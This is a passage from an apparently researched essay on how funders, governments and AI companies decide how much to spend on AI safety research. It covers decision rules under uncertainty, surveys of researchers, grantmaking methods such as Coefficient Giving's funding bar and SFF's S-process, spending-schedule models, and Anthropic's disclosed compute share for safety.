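| Restrictive | No alternative is better on any estimate | Neither choice is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely permissible only if the estimates agree that it is | The answer is indeterminate |

None of these rules determines what the funder should do. Greaves admits that it may be correct to take the simpler approach of settling on one set of probabilities and using the average. If the funder thinks the good effect 60% likely and the bad one 40% likely, the expected reduction is about 1 in 70,000, which is enough under A and B but not under C.

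It helps to ask how much the effect of a piece of research depends on circumstances. The philosopher Simon Friederich uses David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation to separate the types of cluelessness. A cause is insensitive if it would have had the same effect in somewhat different circumstances. A test that makes a company cancel a faulty medical system prevents injuries in almost any circumstances. Whether a new theory of alignment speeds up a race between companies may depend on who reads it, what they are building and what their rivals do next. It is therefore easier to be confident about whether the test helps or harms than about whether the theory does.

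### Valuations without limits

A robust verdict of "too little" also requires a lower limit on V. It doesn't need an upper limit, because research that repays its cost at $30 trillion also repays it at any higher figure. A verdict of "too much" needs only an upper limit.

Counting the huge number of people who might live in the future therefore makes only the "too much" verdict harder to reach. If their lives can make V arbitrarily large, even a minute reduction in risk is worth $1 billion, and nobody can show that there is too much research unless its effect is zero or negative. Someone who places almost no value on avoiding a catastrophe can similarly block every claim of "too little". If the range of valuations includes both extremes, it will never give a robust verdict on research that reduces the risk.

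Anyone who uses the test has to exclude some valuations and give a reason. For a public budget, a government could reasonably use the range of figures its own agencies use, since officials already defend those figures in other decisions. But that choice won't persuade someone who thinks the agencies are wrong.

### Disputes about who counts

Valuations A, B and C include only Americans. Counting all 8 billion people at $10 million each raises V to $8 × 10¹⁶ and lowers the break-even effect to 1 in 80 million. Jones's first $1 billion, which fails under A, would then be an excellent purchase. The choice between these figures depends on what the American government owes foreigners, which no one can determine from evidence about AI.

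Disagreement about future people is harder to handle because it can change the sign of V as well as its size. Shulman and Thornley's calculation works without counting future people. But some people think a larger population would make the world worse, as in the argument over bednets. Someone who held that view strongly enough about all future generations might not regard human survival as a benefit at all. That person and an advocate of safety research can use the tests to find exactly where they disagree, but the tests can't bring them to the same verdict.

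### Choosing the smallest possible regret

The economist Charles Manski has recommended another approach, minimax regret, for public planners who can't attach probabilities to the possible outcomes. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The planner finds the largest regret each option could cause, then picks the option with the smallest.

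Under valuation B, a reduction in risk of 1 in 14,000 is worth about $24 billion, or $23 billion after paying for the research. The regrets are:

| Choice | If research lowers the risk by 1 in 14,000 | If it has no effect | If it raises the risk by 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Refuse | $23 billion | $0 | $0 |

If the planner considers only the first two possibilities, the largest regret from spending is $1 billion and the largest from refusing is $23 billion, so the planner spends. Including the third raises the largest regret from spending to $25 billion, which makes refusing the better choice.

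The rule can also lead to a compromise. If the planner can buy part of the programme and the effects are proportional to the share bought, buying about 96% of it minimises the largest regret in the first case, and buying just under half does so in the second. Manski favours this sort of diversification, partly because trying two policies at once helps to show which works better.

Minimax regret gives an answer where the three tests don't, but the answer depends heavily on which possibilities the planner lists. The third column has the same influence whether the planner thinks harm is quite likely or barely conceivable. A planner who includes both valuations will also usually follow A, because every benefit or harm to human life is ten times as large under A as under B. If V has no upper limit, the regret from refusing is unlimited, and so is the regret from spending if harm is possible. The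 rule is most useful for a funder who can list the serious possibilities and wants protection against a very bad mistake.

### What AI researchers say about priorities

Several surveys have asked AI researchers whether safety research should have a higher priority. The research group AI Impacts ran one in 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of the 1,329 people who answered the question said society should prioritise safety research more than it does now.

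The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business website Portfolio, reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a separate survey of machine-learning researchers in which 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. It notes that different definitions of safety may explain part of that rise.

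The question is loosely worded. Its definition of safety research covers any AI research that aims mainly to reduce risks, and one of its examples is policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. A respondent might want more of that policy research but no more work on alignment. The question also doesn't mention cost. People who would add 10% to the budget give much the same answer as those who would multiply it by a hundred, and respondents don't have to say what they would cut.

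The answers have hardly changed, although the number of full-time safety workers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 by the counts described earlier. If respondents had a fixed target in mind, the growth should have satisfied some of them. Perhaps they thought the danger had grown just as fast, or perhaps few of them knew how much research there was.

### Whether the agreement is evidence

Agreement among a large majority of experts is stronger evidence if they formed their opinions independently. If they all took their opinion from the same essay, the others add almost nothing to the evidence from the first, as with studies that all rely on one test.

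People who work on AI read many of the same papers and news stories, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. The problem is greater in small communities. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader suspected that memos shared before a meeting had influenced the answers. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before they read the memos, but agreed that the effect was real.

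The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. For the latest AI Impacts survey, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if people worried about AI risk were three times as likely to respond. Correcting for that would lower the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad from 40% to about 20%.

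The same adjustment would turn the latest survey's 72% into about 46%. The adjusted figure would be exactly half if supporters of more safety research were about 2.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else. That difference is large but not impossible when nine in ten people don't reply.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the person who led the survey argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

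Question wording seems to affect answers about safety research less than it affects forecasts. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts tried two versions of the safety research question in 2023 and found no significant difference between the answers.

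Support for more safety research also extends well beyond the people who want AI to develop more slowly. In the latest survey, 72% wanted more safety research, while 34% preferred slower development, 34% preferred faster development and 29% preferred the present pace. This is some evidence that people who disagree about AI as a whole can still agree that there is too little safety research, as one would expect if that verdict were robust.

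But respondents who want more research may want different kinds, for different reasons. In the same survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. A funder who spent $1 billion on preventing extinction might disappoint many people who asked for more safety research.

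Expertise in building AI also gives no one special authority over V in V × Δp > C, and even specialists are unsure about Δp. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI, partly because of "considerable uncertainty" about which directions reduce risk most for a given effort. The majority view is modest evidence that a well-chosen increase would be worth having, but almost no evidence of how large it should be. A survey could provide better evidence by asking each respondent how much another $1 billion would lower a stated risk, and what they would give up to pay for it.

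## How philanthropic and public funders decide how much to buy

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, starts with the money its donors have, rather than first working out the best amount of research. It divides that money between several broad aims and sets a standard that each grant must meet. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces a total and combines several people's judgements to decide how to divide it. Governments usually fix a budget and invite researchers to compete for it.

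### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One focuses on measurable gains in health and income, often for the world's poorest people, and another on preventing global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. The other two focus on scientific progress and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving thinks no common scale can rank all four, so it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

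Dividing money between areas can make sense even when a common scale exists for comparing them. If returns fall quickly within each area, a funder who puts everything into one will pay for weak projects there while excellent ones elsewhere go unfunded.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause a fixed sum every year, because this implies inconsistent relative values. Suppose another $1 million would achieve the following:

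| | Spent on AI safety | Spent on health |
|---|---|---|
| This year | Lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million | Saves 300 lives |
| Next year | Lowers it by 3 in 100 million | Saves 200 lives |

A funder who moves $1 million from AI safety to health this year, and $1 million the other way next year, saves 100 more lives and lowers the risk by 2 in 100 million. Both causes gain, so the swap is an improvement however many lives a reduction in risk is worth. Sempere thinks funders could probably fix this flaw by allowing trades between worldviews, though they would need to do more estimation than they do now to find good trades. They would still have to decide how much money each worldview should start with.

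### The last dollar

A funder can keep money it doesn't give away this year for later grants, so the alternative to a grant today is the weakest grant it would otherwise make before the money runs out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this the "last dollar". In the inequality V × Δp > C, C is the value of that last grant.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explained that in 2015 the organisation assumed its last dollar would go to people in extreme poverty as cash, because a funder could give away billions that way at any time. A grant had to look clearly better than that. For work that mainly helped Americans, the standard was a return of more than $100 per dollar.

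By 2016 Karnofsky thought the last dollar might do much better than cash transfers. He imagined four ways in which the organisation might later find billions of dollars' worth of outstanding grants, including a change of mind about the importance of future generations and the growth of a cause such as AI safety. If each has an independent 10% chance of happening and would make the last dollar five times as good as a dollar to GiveWell's top charities, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The last dollar is then worth at least 1.7 times (0.34 × 5) as much as a dollar to those charities, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing.

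The 10% and the factor of five were illustrations, and Karnofsky called his conclusion "very tentative, unstable". He also admitted that it helped little with particular grants, whose value depended on the same unanswered questions. If the organisation had followed each change in its estimate, its yearly gifts to GiveWell's charities could have swung by more than $100 million. He preferred to review how it divided money between causes about once a year and to make any cuts slowly. This lets grantees plan, but it also means that the organisation may allocate money using an outdated estimate for some time.

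The organisation limited its giving to 5% of available capital a year while it was learning, and in 2016 it expected to stay under that limit. It also avoided filling the whole funding gap of every good project, because other donors might then stop looking for such projects.

### A bar set by the budget

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future. Funders linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had disappeared when it collapsed, and shares in Meta, a major source of Open Philanthropy's money, had fallen. Karnofsky's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023) describes how the staff chose a new standard, or "bar":

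1. They ranked nearly all their grants of the previous 18 months, and some by FTX-linked funders. Of any two grants, the one they would make if they could make only one ranked higher. They sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant separately from the next.
2. They estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years.
3. They divided the list into tiers and chose a cut-off that gave a sustainable rate of spending, with room to grow.

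The second step is to calculate annual spending. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a $10 billion fund could spend $800 million a year (8% of its original capital) for about 20 years before running out, or $550 million a year (5.5%) for about 50.

The staff decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the previous 18 months' grants, by value, would have met the stricter standard, and about 70% would have met the looser one.

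Karnofsky thought the ideal method would compare each grant's value per dollar with that of the weakest grant the funder would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but he trusted none of the resulting recommendations more than informal judgement. The tiers avoid this problem because they require only a ranking, and the size of the fortune determines total spending.

As a result, a fall in the stock market can raise the bar for safety research even if the danger from AI hasn't changed. Open Philanthropy raised the bar for its global health grants too, partly because its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. This is reasonable for the funder, because having less money means giving up better grants, which raises C. But a project that falls just below the bar may still be well worth its cost to society. The funder rejects it because it has better uses for its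 own money, which doesn't mean that the world has enough safety research.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving decides which problems to work on before it looks at grants. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* lists three criteria that the funder uses in place of a direct measure of cost-effectiveness: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little money and attention others give it), and tractability (whether more money could lead to significant progress).

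People in effective altruism often write the three as a product:

**good per dollar = (good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ dollars)**

If AI poses a 1% risk to 340 million American lives, each valued at $10 million, removing a hundredth of that risk is worth $340 billion. If the field has spent $10 billion so far and each doubling of that total cuts the risk by 5%, spending another $100 million would raise the total by 1% and remove about 0.07% of the risk. The benefit would be about $240 per dollar. If the field had already spent $100 billion, it would be about $24 per dollar.

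Coefficient Giving uses the criteria to guide its judgement. Over the past decade it has come to give more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because it found that problems that looked hopeless could become tractable a few years later. It also funds work on crowded problems if they are important enough and it can find a good opportunity.

It compares cancer with tuberculosis to show how attention can be out of proportion to importance. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money. That is a good reason to look into tuberculosis, though it doesn't prove that tuberculosis gets too little. In *tlevin's quick takes*, tlevin complains more broadly, and admits to exaggerating, that the concept of neglectedness "has been a disaster" for effective altruism. tlevin would rather people looked directly at how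 important a problem is and how much progress more money would bring now, though neglectedness may help someone scanning thousands of causes. In the formula, neglectedness matters only because returns diminish, so someone who can estimate the effect of the next dollar directly doesn't need it.

If a problem looks promising after interviews and some reading, an investigator reviews the literature, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes trial grants. Coefficient Giving enters the field if it finds enough grants above its bar and the right person to lead the work. A shortage of suitable leaders can therefore keep it out of a field that scores well on all three criteria.

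### A billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than twice what it committed in 2024. In about September 2026 it said it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Only part of this money pays for research. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

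One reason Coefficient Giving is spending more is that it thinks powerful AI may arrive sooner than it used to expect. The programme's director cites rapid progress, the spread of AI systems that write software on their own, and AI companies' revenue growth. Another reason is that new donors may soon bring much more money into the field. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

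The expected donors also affect the last-dollar comparison. When FTX's money disappeared, many good projects lost a funder and Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants. If other donors now arrive and pay for the best projects, Coefficient Giving's own last dollar will do less good, and it should make weaker grants today. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organisation had already directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes.

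These are good reasons to spend faster, but they don't explain why the right figure is $1 billion instead of $500 million or $2 billion. The practical limit is staff time, so Coefficient Giving now decides faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million grant to set up an institute for mathematicians took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving has also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Bigger and faster grants let the same staff give away more money, but leave them less time to ask whether a project might do harm or would have gone ahead anyway.

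### How SFF combines several people's judgements

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, its funders agree on six "recommenders" for a round, who read the applications and discuss them in a series of meetings. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the central tool as a table of marginal utility functions, which are curves showing how much good each extra dollar does. The process works roughly like this:

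1. For each application they assess, recommenders state the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing. They can also bend the curve between those points.
2. They read one another's notes, discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct more money.
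4. A program gives $1,000 to the recommender with the highest value on the funder's curves, and passes it to the applicant with the highest value on that recommender's curves. It lowers the values to reflect the gift and repeats until the money runs out.

Suppose there are two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and three applicants. They give the first dollar to each applicant these values:

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
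|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10 | 0 |
| Theory group | 0 | 8 |
| Training course | 5 | 4 |

Each value falls by 1 for every $100,000 the applicant receives from either Ana or Ben, until it reaches zero. The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so the program alternates between them.

If the total is $1.2 million, each directs $600,000. Ana sends all of hers to the laboratory, whose value to her falls from 10 to 4. Ben sends his first $400,000 to the theory group. By then its value to him has fallen to 4, the same as the training course, so he splits his last $200,000 equally between the two. The laboratory receives $600,000, the theory group $500,000 and the course $100,000.

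Ana and Ben disagree completely about testing and theory, and the process doesn't require them to settle it. If Ben multiplied all his numbers by a thousand, the grants would be the same, because the program compares his values only with one another. The funder's curves take the place of a common unit by determining whose judgement directs the next dollar.

The same curves give a different allocation for each total:

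| Total | Laboratory | Theory group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $1.2 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| $1.8 million | $800,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |

The curves do set an upper limit, because neither recommender sees any value in giving more once the three applicants have received $2.3 million between them. Below that limit, the process takes the total as given. With $1.2 million, Ben's last $1,000 goes to something he rates 3 on his own scale, but nobody knows how a 3 compares with the value of a malaria net or a grant next year.

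Recommenders can also gain by hiding what they like. If Ben says the course is worthless, all his $600,000 goes to the theory group, and Ana gives the course $50,000. By his true values, he gains 2.5 from the extra $100,000 for theory and loses about 1.6 from the $50,000 cut to the course. Open discussion makes such tactics harder but not impossible.

One enthusiastic recommender is enough to get an applicant funded, even if the others dislike the project. This helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject. The same rule is dangerous when a project might increase the risk from AI, because Ana can give the theory group a zero but can't use her curves to stop Ben from funding it. The funders make the final decision and can still refuse.

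The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a giving range of $20 million to $40 million for 2026 before its recommenders had finished their work. Of this, $6 million to $12 million is for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used the middle of the full range, $30 million, as its forecast of SFF's giving to AI safety, which is probably too high because it includes money for those other rounds.

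### Spending now or later

A funder with a fixed fortune also has to decide how much to spend each year. Suppose $100 million grows by 5% a year. In five years it will be $128 million, but if there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives before then, the expected amount available before AGI is only $77 million. Waiting is better only if a dollar will buy enough extra research later to make up for the expected loss of $23 million.

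A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 works out the best schedule for a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. The funder can buy research or influence over how companies develop AI, and whatever the funder doesn't spend earns interest. In simplified form, the funder maximises

**chance of success = ∫ a(t) × S(R, I) × D(t) dt**

Here a(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and S is the chance that it goes well given the research (R) and influence (I) accumulated by then. D(t) accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. S follows an S-shaped curve, so the returns to extra preparation can rise at first and diminish later.

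The user enters the likely dates for AGI, how hard it is to make AGI safe, how fast the funder's capital grows and how quickly returns diminish. The user can also include a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder spends all its remaining capital.

With the modellers' inputs, the best schedule was to spend at least 5% of capital a year, while they estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. If safety was hard, the best rate was about 35% a year over the rest of the decade if AGI was likely around 2030, and about 6.5% a year if AGI was likely around 2050. The gain over spending a constant 4% a year ranged from under 2% to nearly 40%, and was largest when AGI was near.

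The economist Philip Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for a funder who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect what AI companies and others do. A funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond. If Coefficient Giving spends more this year, for example, other donors may save their money. Trammell modelled the problem as a simple game between funders, which is partly why he reached different conclusions.

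He also found errors that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable. One error made the value of spending after the fire alarm, relative to spending before it, depend on the unit of money, so switching from dollars to millions of dollars could change the advice. One of the modellers, who had not yet worked through the other errors, replied that this one did not affect the main results because they assumed no spending after the alarm.

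One commenter objected that lowering the bar far enough to spend so much would be a terrible idea, because the extra projects might do harm or damage the field's reputation. The model assumes that there is always another useful project to buy, if only a slightly worse one. Its case for spending sooner when AGI looks near is still sound, but its percentages are not reliable enough to set a budget. Even a corrected version would only address how to spread an existing fortune over time, not whether AI safety should have received it.

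### Fixed budgets and competitions

Some funders announce a sum in advance and have researchers compete for it. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced a $10 million programme of AI safety research and made 27 grants. Public programmes often work the same way. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, including contributions from other governments, companies and charities. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with part of the money from Open Philanthropy.

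A competition can rank proposals, but it doesn't show whether the fund was the right size. Suppose a £15 million fund attracts requests for £60 million, leaving three-quarters of the money requested unfunded. That gap can overstate the shortage, because many weak teams will apply if the application form is short. Doubling the number of hopeless proposals would widen the gap without changing the value of the next grant.

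A government could instead start from a target. If it wanted three independent teams to test every major new AI system for dangerous abilities, it could estimate the cost of the tests and budget that amount. Officials would then have to defend the target, and critics could ask whether two teams would be enough.

### Signs of a wrong amount

The most direct evidence is the quality of the proposals a funder only just accepts or rejects. A funder is buying too little if the best proposal it rejects would do more good per dollar than the last dollar it would spend elsewhere, and too much if the weakest proposal it accepts would do less. The value of survival again cancels out if both uses of the money reduce the same risk.

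Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down good proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives several reasons, other than a shortage of money, why a good organisation may not get funding. In a comment on the post, Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The post's author replied that some organisations want money from a wider range of donors, some are waiting for someone to investigate them, and some could do good with more money but not enough to meet the bar for funding. Only the last reason suggests that Coefficient Giving should spend the money elsewhere. If an organisation is just waiting to be investigated, the money may sit unused even though the grant is worth making.

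In that case, the scarce resource is the grantmaker's time. By the post's estimate, a new grantmaker would grant more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise wait another year. A donor who wants more safety research may therefore do better to pay for people who can find and check projects than to give to a fund that can't spend what it has.

When a call attracts few good applications, it suggests a shortage of good applicants rather than money. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that they hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps they considered critical. More money on the same terms would probably do little to fill those gaps, so they have begun to recruit founders for new organisations. They closed one open call to make time for this, so a closed call doesn't prove that good applicants have run out.

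The best check on the bar would be how the grants turn out. A funder could record each grant's tier when it makes the grant, and some years later ask reviewers who don't know the tier to judge the results. If tier 5 grants had mostly achieved nothing, the funder should raise its bar. If they had done nearly as well as tier 2 grants, either returns diminish slowly or the staff can't tell good projects from mediocre ones. Reviewers could also follow rejected applicants who found money elsewhere, since SFF and Coefficient Giving consider many of the same organisations.

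Outsiders can't run this check on the 2023 tiers, because Open Philanthropy published few details of the bar. Readers asked for the full list, and several grantees offered to have their rankings published. Others feared that people would treat a rough ranking of grants as a judgment of whole organisations.

Even with the list, the check would need to cover many grants. If one borderline grant in 50 produces nearly all the value, a group of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no successes. Reviewers would also have to judge what would have happened without the money. A commenter called Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight, but whether that is fair depends on what OpenAI would have done without it.

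## How AI companies set the amount, and rules that would set it for them

AI companies don't have to apply for grants because they have their own computers and researchers. Their managers decide how much of each to use for safety. Outsiders rarely see the result, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed some of this information in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of the paper's three measurements is how the company divides its computing power.

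### One week at Anthropic

From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluation tests and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) as examples of that work.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, reported that it was safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI carried out itself. Infobae reported the same, as did Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg, reported that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending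 on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of R&D computing power that AI-driven research used. Soni's reading has the most support, and Ghaffary's range fits it, although monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

If Soni is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's R&D computing power, because safety's 12% share of that half would already be 6% of the whole. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining work was 4%. This is slight evidence against Chan and colleagues' worry that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research. But the largest training runs may fall mostly outside AI-driven research, and excluding them would raise safety's share of the other work that isn't AI-driven. Infobae notes that safety research usually needs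 less computing power than training the biggest models.

The 6% also depends on how Anthropic classified work that advanced both safety and capability. Soni reports that when computing power advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and that it called the resulting figure conservative. If, for example, 10% of R&D computing power was of this kind, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

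Anthropic produced these figures itself, but it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such measures. Other large AI companies don't seem to publish an equivalent share.

### A rough figure in dollars

Anthropic filed a public prospectus for selling its shares on 26 October 2026. In an earlier draft, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, it did not disclose how much it spent on safety research. Accounts of the public version give figures for computing but none for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the computing bill for the first half of 2026, partly by its own estimates:

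| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $0.36 billion for safety in half a year. At that rate, one company would spend about $0.7 billion a year on computing for safety, or 40% of what philanthropists expected to give to the whole field in 2026.

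The estimate is unreliable. It assumes that the share from one week in July held for the previous six months, but a single large training run could change the share a great deal from month to month. If the true average was between 3% and 12%, the cost was between about $180 million and $710 million. The $5.93 billion also includes the cost of staff using Claude for ordinary office work, which is not R&D, and leaves out safety researchers' salaries.

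The number of staff gives another reason for doubt. Glass.ai found 119 people doing safety work at Anthropic. At $500,000 a year each, they would cost about $30 million in half a year, and the computers would cost twelve times as much. This is possible, because experiments on large models are expensive. One would also expect such a high ratio if many researchers outside the 119 did some safety work, as Anthropic said when it complained about the count.

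Some spending on safety is not counted as safety research. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay may cost the company more than $360 million even if it uses no computing power for safety.

### What the company gives up

For a company that is short of computing power, C is higher than the bill for the chips. Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or $6.84 for each dollar spent. At that average rate, the computing power it used for safety could have brought in about $2.4 billion. The actual loss is probably smaller, since additional customers may pay less than the average and not every chip suits every task.

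The same calculation applies to capability research, which gets about 94% of the R&D computing power. Anthropic presumably accepts that much larger sacrifice because it expects new models to earn the money back. According to The Indian Express, the company told investors in the draft that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. It also told them that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

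Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. A company can lose customers quickly by releasing models late, but it may never find out whether a safety project prevented a disaster. The blogger thezvi read the public prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic won't slow development of the most powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Why a model provider may invest too little

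Even without a rival, a company that sells access to its models may do too little to make them safe. In Tsoy's model of the supply chain, mentioned in the first section, the competing firms could be travel agencies that use the provider's chatbot to answer customers. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for access.
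3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

The chatbot makes a travel agency cheaper to run, but sometimes it gives bad legal advice or offends someone. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

**cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β**

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the model's errors are, and β ("beta") measures how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of errors takes four times as much data. The provider's data helps a firm less than the same amount of the firm's own data, which fits its business better, but the provider's data helps every firm at once.

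Suppose the provider could spend $3 million on safety training that would save five travel agencies $1 million each, or $5 million in total. If it could collect only 40% of those savings through higher fees, it would receive $2 million, which is less than the training costs, so it wouldn't do the training. It would do the training if it could collect 80%, or $4 million. In Tsoy's model, the provider may underinvest because of spillovers, which are the savings it can't charge for.

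In this model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. A strict minimum also cuts their profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly or the provider may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

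The model covers only ordinary errors, whose number falls smoothly as safety data grows. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A firm that is fined or loses reputation over its chatbot's errors has a reason to pay the provider for a safer one. But most victims of a catastrophe would have no part in the bargaining over fees, so the shortfall could be much larger for catastrophic risks. The model can't be used to estimate how much larger.

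### Promising a fixed share

A company or government can avoid putting a value on safety research by giving it a fixed share of its resources. In 2023, OpenAI promised research on aligning superintelligent AI 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years.

The words "so far" matter because AI companies' computing power grows quickly. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power in the first year. It uses 100 units that year, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three years, for a total of 1,500. If the promise means 20 units every year, safety gets 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it means 20 units over all four years, safety gets 1.3%.

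In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20%. The pledge gave the team no way to enforce it, and outsiders had no figures to check it against.

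In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be about $2 billion in half a year, more than five times the rough estimate above. That $2 billion would include spending on ethical use, so the amount for preventing serious harm could be much smaller.

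Johnson's objection to giving science a fixed percentage of national income also applies to these shares. A third is the right amount only if that happens to be the point where the returns to further safety research fall to the value of the best alternative. A fixed share would not adjust if safety research turned out to be twice as productive, even though the best share would probably change.

A fixed share still has practical advantages. People who disagree about V can accept the same percentage, and a company can plan around it. If every company has to meet it, none loses ground to a less careful rival.

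### What minimum shares do to capability research

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed setting minimum shares of AI companies' computing power for certain uses. In its example, at least 70% of a company's computing power would serve customers and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

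The proposal would change capability research more than safety research. In economist Li Gan's models, a company at full speed gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The proposed shares would multiply the computing power for safety research by five and cut that for capability research to a tenth. Gan assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power, so capability research would slow to about 32% of its former pace.

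The proposal would also require Anthropic to at least double the share of its computing bill that goes to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving paying customers, or 34% with free access included.

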